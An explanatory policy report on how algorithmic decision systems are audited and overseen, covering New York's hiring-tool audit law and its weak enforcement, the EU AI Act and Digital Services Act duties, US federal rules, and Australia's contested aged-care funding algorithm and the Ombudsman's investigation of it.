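There were also plain breaches of the rule. It requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, though some of the other employers may not have needed one because they had stopped using the tool.

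### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's office also audits governments' own use of AI (City & State, 2026). Timko and Schmidt describe the enforcement audit in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

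DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information and complaints line, and trying to report violations. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why.

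The Comptroller's staff then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 possible violations in the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for the review or consulted the city's technology office.

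Nobody has yet tested these 17 possible violations in a hearing, and one company may account for several of them. The comparison is still a serious criticism of DCWP, since both teams looked at the same companies. These were also the easiest cases, because all 32 companies had published something DCWP could read. It would have no such documents for an employer that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives few will see little evidence whatever employers are doing. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to research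 why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller identified. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. A 26 November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), describes plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged violations of laws protecting delivery workers. DoorDash must set up a system through which workers can send details of their trips straight to the department, which will no longer depend on the company's own account.

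Nothing comparable has happened in hiring. WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as a law that DCWP enforces, without describing a case, and public sources contain no clear example of a fine under it. There could still be a fine or settlement that neither side publicised. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists no change to the hiring-tool rule. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but this law does not change Local Law 144.

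### Is it cheaper to ignore the law?

An employer that cared only about money would compare the price of an audit with the fine it could expect for not having one:

expected fine = chance of a complaint × chance it reaches DCWP × chance DCWP recognises the violation × fine

A violation that lasts all year costs $547,500 at the top rate of $1,500 a day. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and there is a 20% chance that someone complains during the year. Both figures are invented, and the second is probably too high given how few complaints DCWP receives. The Comptroller's tests suggest how likely a complaint is to reach DCWP and how likely DCWP is to then find the violation. A quarter of the calls got through, and DCWP found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17.

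| Situation | Complaint reaches DCWP | DCWP recognises the violation | Expected yearly fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Comptroller found it | 25% | 1 in 17 | $1,600 |
| All complaints get through | 100% | 1 in 17 | $6,400 |
| DCWP recognises every violation | 25% | 100% | $27,400 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | $109,500 |

On these assumptions, an employer would save about $18,000 a year by ignoring the law. Repairing the telephone line would not change that, but competent reviews would, even if most complaints still failed to reach the right office. The maximum fine is high enough that a 3.7% chance of detection would make a $20,000 audit worthwhile.

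The inputs are rough. Complaints made online may reach DCWP more reliably than calls. The 1 in 17 figure comes from flaws in published audits and assumes that all 17 were real. A missing audit is easier to notice than such a flaw, but harder to prove unlawful. The law leaves unclear whether each applicant, job posting or tool counts as a separate violation, so the fine could be much larger. It could also be much smaller. A fine of $500 a day for 30 days would total $15,000, less than the assumed price of the audit even if detection were certain.

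The calculation also leaves out the cost of publishing a bad result. A ratio of 0.7 on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues argue that such cases can cost far more than the city's fines, which gives employers a reason to hide a bad audit or never commission one. They cite a federal settlement over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That settlement cost $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines, but a private lawsuit on behalf of many applicants could cost more.

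An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects alone. In December 2025, however, New York State added the right to bring such cases to its human rights law, according to the National Law Review. An employer that avoids an audit can still lose a case in the state, and it will have missed the chance to find the problem first.

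An employer's cheapest option may be to avoid the audit lawfully by giving its software no more weight than an interview, since it then owes no audit and no fine. Higher penalties or better detection would make this option more attractive. Wright and colleagues would close the loophole by applying the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. With both changes, DCWP could treat a missing audit as a violation once it knew that an employer used such a tool.

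### What the law has achieved

The law's defenders can point to a public record that did not exist before. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into an open dataset, and DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller could not have shown that DCWP had missed problems if the companies' audits had not been public.

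The law has also created work for auditors. NYSSCPA reports that ConductorAI alone had completed audits for a few dozen technology vendors by January 2024. But Groves and colleagues concluded from 16 interviews with practitioners and other experts that the law has not produced a working system of audits, because it left auditors, vendors and employers to decide for themselves what counts as a covered tool or an independent auditor.

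Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it is achieving some first steps. They think its best chance of changing the industry is by making employers stop, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. The deterrence calculation would not predict this, so some employers evidently respond to more than the expected fine.

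Dropping a tool helps applicants only if its replacement is fairer. If an employer abandons software with a ratio of 0.85 and goes back to managers whose choices have a ratio of 0.7, the disadvantaged group is worse off. No audit will record this, because the law does not require audits of human decisions. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers publish figures for the alternative as well. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring.

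## What does the law require once a system is in use?

New York's hiring law requires one outside audit a year for a single kind of decision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many more kinds of decision but relies mainly on companies to check their own systems. Its main duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The second includes some AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

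The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the operator, which it calls the "deployer". An agency that builds its own model is both.

### When do the duties begin?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
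|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and incidents |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission's template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older systems intended for public authorities |

On the most natural reading, providers don't have to report incidents under Article 73 until December 2027 at the earliest. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page dates the reporting duty to August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later date.

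The delay for Annex III is 16 months. The European Union says this is mainly because the technical standards that providers need are late, and so are the national authorities that would supervise those providers.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the rules begin, the Act applies only once someone significantly changes its design. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027. It can keep selling the same version in 2029, and neither the company nor its new customers will have any of the high-risk duties. A rival that launches in January 2028 must comply in full. The exemption also gives the first company a reason to avoid major repairs, because a significant redesign would bring its tool under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

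Whether the Act covers an optimisation model depends on how the model works. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Omnibus lists "search and optimisation" among the AI technologies used for classifying assessors, so an optimisation model can qualify. A points table whose weights a committee chose probably doesn't, because people have decided how every input affects the result.

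A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the system's use is on the Annex III list. It must document this assessment, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. This improves on New York, where an employer that considers itself exempt leaves no record. However, the Omnibus removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the database entry, so the public will be able to see that a provider claimed an exemption but not why.

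### Who does what when a fault appears?

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, bias and security. They must follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

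Article 72 sets no measures, thresholds or intervals for monitoring. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt it, three months before the first providers need a plan. The European Union argues that this lets providers design monitoring to suit their own organisation. A single template would fit a credit score and a medical scanner badly, but if every provider chooses its own measures and thresholds, an authority will struggle to tell a good plan from a weak one.

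The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the operator. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system in use.

Suppose the care agency buys its model from a software company, and the model estimates from past cases how much each applicant would benefit. After an update, it scores people with dementia too low. One of them goes without care and suffers a serious injury. Once the duties apply, the response should run as follows:

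1. The agency suspends the system when it has reason to think that normal use puts people at risk. It tells the company and the national authority without undue delay.
2. Because the fault led to serious harm, the agency must also report a "serious incident" immediately, first to the company and then to the authority. If it can't reach the company, it takes over the company's duty to report.
3. The company reports to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the harm. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, according to Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, a software vendor's guide to the Act. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for the most urgent cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
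4. The company investigates and corrects the fault. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.
5. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

This procedure suits sudden failures better than slow ones. The racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in American hospitals did not appear as an incident, because no single patient's score looked wrong. The Act counts a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so discrimination can qualify. But the 15 days begin only when the provider becomes aware of it, so reporting this kind of bias depends on whether the provider's monitoring plan compares groups.

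The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incidents by 2 August 2025. On 26 September 2025, it published a draft and a reporting template for consultation (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

The record-keeping requirement is also weak. Operators must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An operator that deleted its logs after six months could not compare predictions with outcomes years later, as the Wisconsin study did. An authority could argue that six months is too short for a system whose outcomes take longer to appear, but it would have to do so before the operator deletes the logs.

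The provider also depends on operators for much of its data. A company that sells hiring software may never learn whom its customers hired. Barcelona's employment agency often did not find out whom employers hired either. Article 26 requires operators to inform providers "where relevant", which gives them wide discretion to send nothing.

### Most providers may assess themselves

The Act requires high-risk systems to have a conformity assessment, which is a check before launch that the system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without a third-party audit. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations that a national government has approved for the purpose, carry out any outside assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules for Annex III, and the Omnibus contains the current rules for products.

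| System | Who assesses it before launch |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, when the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body |
| All other uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and public benefits | The provider |
| AI in products under Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

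Even in the last row, an outside assessor is not always required. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed official standards. The Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, provided that it also follows standards that cover all the Act's requirements for AI.

The recruitment platform in the Barcelona audit and the care agency's model would both belong in the third row. The Act would not require either to undergo anything like the outside audit that Galdón-Clavell carried out.

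The practical case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and notified bodies have limited capacity. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist. The case against self-assessment is that a provider is poorly placed to notice a mistake in how it has understood the task, such as using cost as a measure of illness.

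A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, not every year. Changes to a self-learning system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider described them in advance. Where a notified body is involved, it periodically audits the provider's quality management system, meaning the provider's internal procedures for design, testing and monitoring. The Omnibus extended the rules on these audits to AI in Annex I products. The audits are the closest thing in the Act to recurring outside review. They mainly examine the provider's procedures, although the notified body may also test the system.

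### What can the authorities do?

Each country has at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also removes unsafe products from shops. It can demand a provider's documents and data. Under Article 74, it can also examine source code if other checks have proved insufficient. Under Article 79, it can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, normally within 15 working days. National equality bodies can obtain documents through the authority when they need them for their work.

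The Omnibus gave some of this supervision to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff, and the office may appoint independent auditors to help. It can also order a company to retain data, a power Guidehouse lacked when it checked Meta's housing ads.

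The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it. For a company with annual turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is about €137,000 a day.

Article 99 allows fines for breaches of most duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms that it calls small mid-caps. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million has dropped from €15 million to €3 million. The care agency might face no fine, because each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

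These powers are considerable, but no one yet knows how authorities will use them on high-risk systems, because the main duties are not yet in force. New York's experience suggests that the maximum fine will matter less than whether anyone finds the violations. An authority can act on complaints, but someone whose application for care was rejected rarely knows enough about the model to make a useful complaint.

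### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, already requires outside audits. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act. One duty is to assess every year how its service, including its recommendation and advertising systems, could harm society.

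The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has one month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential passages. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

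These audits cover far more than Guidehouse's work for the Meta settlement, but they are less exact. Guidehouse could compare each figure with a numerical target, whereas a duty to assess risks to society has none, so two competent auditors could reach different opinions on the same platform.

The Omnibus links the audits to the AI Act. When AI is part of a very large platform, the European Union describes the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI. The Commission's staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion when they analyse these documents. This plan for using the audits is not evidence that any audit has yet led the Commission to act.

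The plan is also limited because officials who obtain information under one of the two laws may use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Anyone can read the published audit reports, but the confidential passages may contain the evidence an investigator most needs. If the company refuses to let the AI Office use them, the office would have to request the same information under its own powers.

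### US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Federal agencies instead follow M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum of 3 April 2025 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves this role in deciding, for example, who gets federal benefits or how public insurance allocates care. A system stays in this category even if a human oversees the decision.

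Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment. The reviewer still works for the agency, so this is not an outside review.

Once the system is in use, the agency must test it and have people review it periodically, "where feasible". This monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting where the agency uses it. The memorandum sets no interval. People harmed by a decision should get a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.

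Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. This is a stronger remedy than a fine, which one part of the government would pay to another. But each agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can waive a requirement if they find that it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. Pilot projects of limited size and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies should apply them where practicable.

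The memorandum has other limits. It does not apply to private companies or to state agencies, which run many American benefit programmes. Its definition of AI leaves out systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", so it also does not cover a committee's points table. Vought notes that it creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit can't rely on the memorandum alone to sue an agency that failed to monitor its system.

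### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI. It would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, given companies an active duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

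Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's postponement as other signs of that concern. A bipartisan committee had recommended the new approach.

Colorado's replacement law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. That could include software given no more weight than an interview. New York's hiring law exempts such software.

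Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law mostly gives rights to individuals. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review as requirements. A person who reviews one rejected application may well correct an error, but is unlikely to notice from that one case that a tool rejects one group too often. Hospital staff missed the weaknesses of the Epic sepsis model for the same reason. Someone who can obtain the records could still use them to examine many decisions together.

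### How the regimes compare

Colorado does not appear in the table because its new law dropped the compulsory assessments.

| Regime | Who checks | How often | What is published | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider and operator, plus a notified body for some systems | Before launch and after major changes, with monitoring at intervals the provider chooses | A database entry for most uses in Annex III | Usually up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
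| Digital Services Act, very large platforms | An independent auditor, paid by the platform | At least once a year | The audit report and the platform's response, without confidential passages | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| M-25-21, US federal agencies | The agency itself | Periodically, with no fixed interval | A yearly list of AI uses, and summaries of waivers | No fine, but the agency must stop using the system |

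Only the Digital Services Act requires both a regular outside audit and a published report. Under the AI Act, a provider's monitoring plan and results stay in its own files unless an authority asks for them. The public database entry doesn't include them, so outside researchers can't study them as they studied New York's published audits.

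## What can public watchdogs do about a government's algorithm?

When a public agency runs the system, ombudsmen, state auditors, parliaments and tribunals do much of the outside checking, under powers that are older than any AI law. Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public administration, and state auditors examine how agencies spend money and follow rules. Most of these institutions can demand records, but few can change a decision. The table shows what each one can do in Australia's federal government.

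| Body | Can it demand records? | Can it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Yes | No, it recommends |
| Auditor-General | Yes | No, it recommends |
| Parliamentary committee | Yes, though ministers sometimes refuse | No, but Parliament can change the law |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | Yes, for the case before it | Yes, one case at a time |
| Federal courts | Yes, for the case before them | They can rule a decision or a whole scheme unlawful |

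Someone who disputes an aged-care decision normally asks the department to review it first. The reviewer can uphold the decision, change it or make a new one, and the next step is the tribunal, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*. The tribunal generally has the same powers as the official who made the decision and must apply the same rules. If those rules make a computer's answer final, the tribunal can correct the facts entered into the computer but probably can't replace its answer.

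### How Australia's tool sets home-care funding

That problem arose with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which has set the level of government funding for older Australians' home care since 1 November 2025. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters answers about health, mobility and circumstances, using one or more of 11 clinically validated questionnaires. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another rates the urgency of the case, which affects how long the person waits. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

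Internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), describe three layers in the funding algorithm:

1. what the person can and can't do
2. how well the person's needs are already met
3. "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support

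The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations that multiply facts about a person by weights and add up the results. Without the weights, nobody outside the department could recompute a result, so even an applicant who knew that every answer on the form was right could not check the funding level.

The algorithm also learned from experts' estimates of how much support someone with a given set of answers would need, as the Hindustan Times explains. Ideally, its designers would have recorded what care people received and whether it worked. If the experts underestimated the needs of people with dementia, the algorithm will do the same, and comparing its results with the experts' scores would not reveal the mistake. According to the article, errors in the 11 questionnaires also compound when the tool combines them. Some could cancel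 out, though, and nobody has published a measurement of the total error.

The department had tried out a prototype between 17 April and 28 July 2023 to collect a large and representative sample of assessments for designing the funding levels, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2024). The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the 22,002 assessments, and its report is among the released papers. It found that assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This gap is worrying because critics later complained that the tool underestimates cognitive problems.

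Taylor Fry reviewed the data but not the model. It said it would be prudent to run a classification system for a period before letting it determine funding. It also said that its opinion depended on the department being free to leave the final funding decision to a person, and that whether the system could replace that person was outside the review's scope. The outside review therefore did not support the step the department took next.

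### How assessors lost the final say

The trade site HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, and that the software had an override button. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials later told a Senate hearing the decision to remove this power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the guidance was about a year out of date when it appeared.

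The department told assessors about the change on 31 October 2025, the day before the system began. For ongoing home care, they must accept the tool's result. They can override it only to recommend another type of care, such as a place in a nursing home or short-term care at the end of life. The department's legal reason was that section 81-10 of the rules prescribes the criteria for each funding level and does not allow a different result. Its policy reason was that people with similar needs should get similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them.

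Consistency is a benefit because two assessors can easily disagree about the same person, and an override helps applicants whose assessor is generous or whose family is persistent. But a tool can also make the same mistake consistently, such as underfunding everyone with a certain illness by placing them one level too low.

The change also removed a source of evidence. When staff can override a system, a cluster of overrides for one condition is an early sign that something is wrong with the system. The department planned to keep monitoring the override button, but in order to find assessors who were using it outside the guidance. It also promised in its papers to monitor the algorithm's outcomes.

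Some of the most serious complaints soon concerned people with fast-moving illnesses. In a radio interview described by HelloCare (2026), a woman said that her husband, who had motor neurone disease, had gone from 14 hours of care a week to 9.5 under the new tool, and that on some days she could not get him out of bed. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the government announced a priority route for people with this disease on 3 June 2026. The family's case identified a group of patients whose condition changes faster than the system assumed, though a single case can't show how often the tool fails.

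### What 132 changed decisions can't tell us

Liao gives the most detailed figures on formal reviews, reporting 989 requests since November 2025, of which the department had finalised 606 by early June.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

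The first four outcomes add up to only 541, which leaves 65 cases unexplained in the published account. The share of successful requests depends on which cases are counted. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed, but 22% of all those finalised. The 215 withdrawals matter a good deal here, since some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them what they wanted, and others because they gave up or died.

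Requests came in about ten times as fast as in 2024–25, when there were 170 in the whole year. Requests rose partly because there were more assessments. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said in March that there had been 800 requests from more than 180,000 assessments since November, or 0.44%. If the 170 earlier requests came from the roughly 200,000 assessments that the department reports for 2024–25, the earlier rate was about 0.09%, and an assessment became about five times as likely to lead to a request. One possible reason is that assessors could no longer settle a disagreement themselves before the decision went out.

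Rae presented the 0.44% as reassuring, while critics can point to the 59%. Neither figure measures how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample. People who get too much funding have no reason to complain, and those who get too little must notice the problem, ask in writing within 28 days and have the energy for a dispute. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, another federal watchdog, wrote more generally in its submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that complaints place an undue burden on vulnerable people.

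The review figures show little on their own, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose reviewers always reach the right answer, and one tool is wrong in 10% of cases while another is wrong in 1%.

| | Wrong in 10% of cases | Wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with too little funding | 500 | 50 |
| Those among them who ask for a review | 50 | 50 |
| People with correct funding who ask | 36 | 36 |
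| Total requests | 86 | 86 |
| Decisions changed | 50 (58%) | 50 (58%) |

The two tools produce identical review statistics. The only difference is that one in ten underfunded people complains about the first tool, while every underfunded person complains about the second.

Real reviewers are also limited because they must follow the rules themselves. A reviewer who finds that the assessor recorded a fall wrongly can correct the record and get a new result. But if the record is right and the algorithm's weights are wrong, the reviewer may have to affirm the decision. The algorithm could therefore have failed in some of the 92 affirmed decisions.

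A random sample would answer the question much better. Independent clinicians could assess 400 people without seeing the tool's results. If they disagreed with the tool in 20% of cases, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Two clinicians should assess each person, because otherwise nobody could tell a fault in the tool from ordinary disagreement between clinicians.

### What the Ombudsman found, and did not test

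The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in mid-April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). His report came out on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

Anderson was judging it partly against the lessons of Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness 'should have been obvious'* reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from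 381,000 people. A royal commission then recommended safeguards for automated decisions.

*Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the health department had not complied with two of the recommendations. The first was that people should be able to seek a review and read a plain explanation, and that agencies should publish their algorithms and the rules behind them. The second was to create an oversight body for automated decisions, which a health department would struggle to set up on its own.

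The department knew about the first, because an official discussed one of its points in an email on 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch. The official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later, Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions can be right, because the equations are simple enough for an expert to check but the department had not let experts see them. It published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results.

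The report also disputed the department's claim that it had tested the system. The department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had therefore tested the questions and collected a lot of data, but it had not tested the final algorithm and law together, with no option to override the result.

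The department supervised assessors poorly too. It had not checked that all of them had the required clinical qualifications, and it had not made assessment companies follow the quality controls in their contracts, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. It also made too little use of complaints to detect faults, the French site SocialMag (2026) reports. These failures matter more when nobody can override the result, because an unqualified assessor's wrong answer then goes straight into a binding calculation.

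Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important would change the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. Others concern an independent review of the system, clearer explanations of how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so it can't show whether 2% or 20% of applicants have the wrong funding. Some coverage obscures this. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* says that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but no count supports "many". The investigation's report does give strong evidence of poor administration and a good reason to test the tool.

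If a watchdog leaves a central question open, its report can be used to defend the program it investigated. In 2017, under an acting ombudsman, the Ombudsman's office investigated Robodebt and left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of the report. The royal commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", because the scheme's supporters used it to deflect criticism. The 2026 report is far more critical and states what it did not test, so it is harder to misuse in the same way.

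Watchdogs also depend on agencies to hand over evidence. After the royal commission revealed that staff had withheld crucial material about Robodebt, Anderson asked for a standing right to enter agencies and search their electronic records and IT systems, according to The Mandarin's *Ombud demands new teeth to stop next robodebt*.

### Why "unreasonable" is weaker than "unlawful"

A case from 2025 shows how much a finding depends on the law governing the system. Australia's employment department used software that cancelled job seekers' payments when they missed required activities. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that an official had to consider each person's circumstances first, but nobody changed the software. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it cancelled payments for 9,642 people, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. Anderson found this "contrary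 to law". The department accepted every recommendation, began reviewing the cases and started paying compensation.

But neither the Ombudsman nor the department's own quality checks discovered that fault. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

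The law on job seekers' payments required human judgement, but the software left it out. In home care, the law itself excludes human judgement, so the department could answer the Ombudsman by pointing to the rules, and it only "noted" the recommendation on overrides.

The government offered narrower remedies instead. Under an escalation process for complex cases, assessors can refer a doubtful result and change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. Anderson doubted this was enough. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and it has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. That review could fill the largest gap in the evidence if it includes a clinical test on a random sample. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that an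 earlier internal review, announced in June 2026, covered only how the system sets priorities and left out human oversight.

### What Parliament added

Unlike the other watchdogs, Parliament can change the rules, but only if both houses agree. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Labor controls the lower house, so the bill could not become law without the party's support. The vote still led Rae, who had said in March that the tool was "doing a good job", to promise a mechanism of the government's own.

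In November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee urged the government to change the law immediately so that a person can intervene during an assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. A correction during the assessment takes effect immediately, but a review can take up to 90 days, a long time for someone with motor neurone disease.

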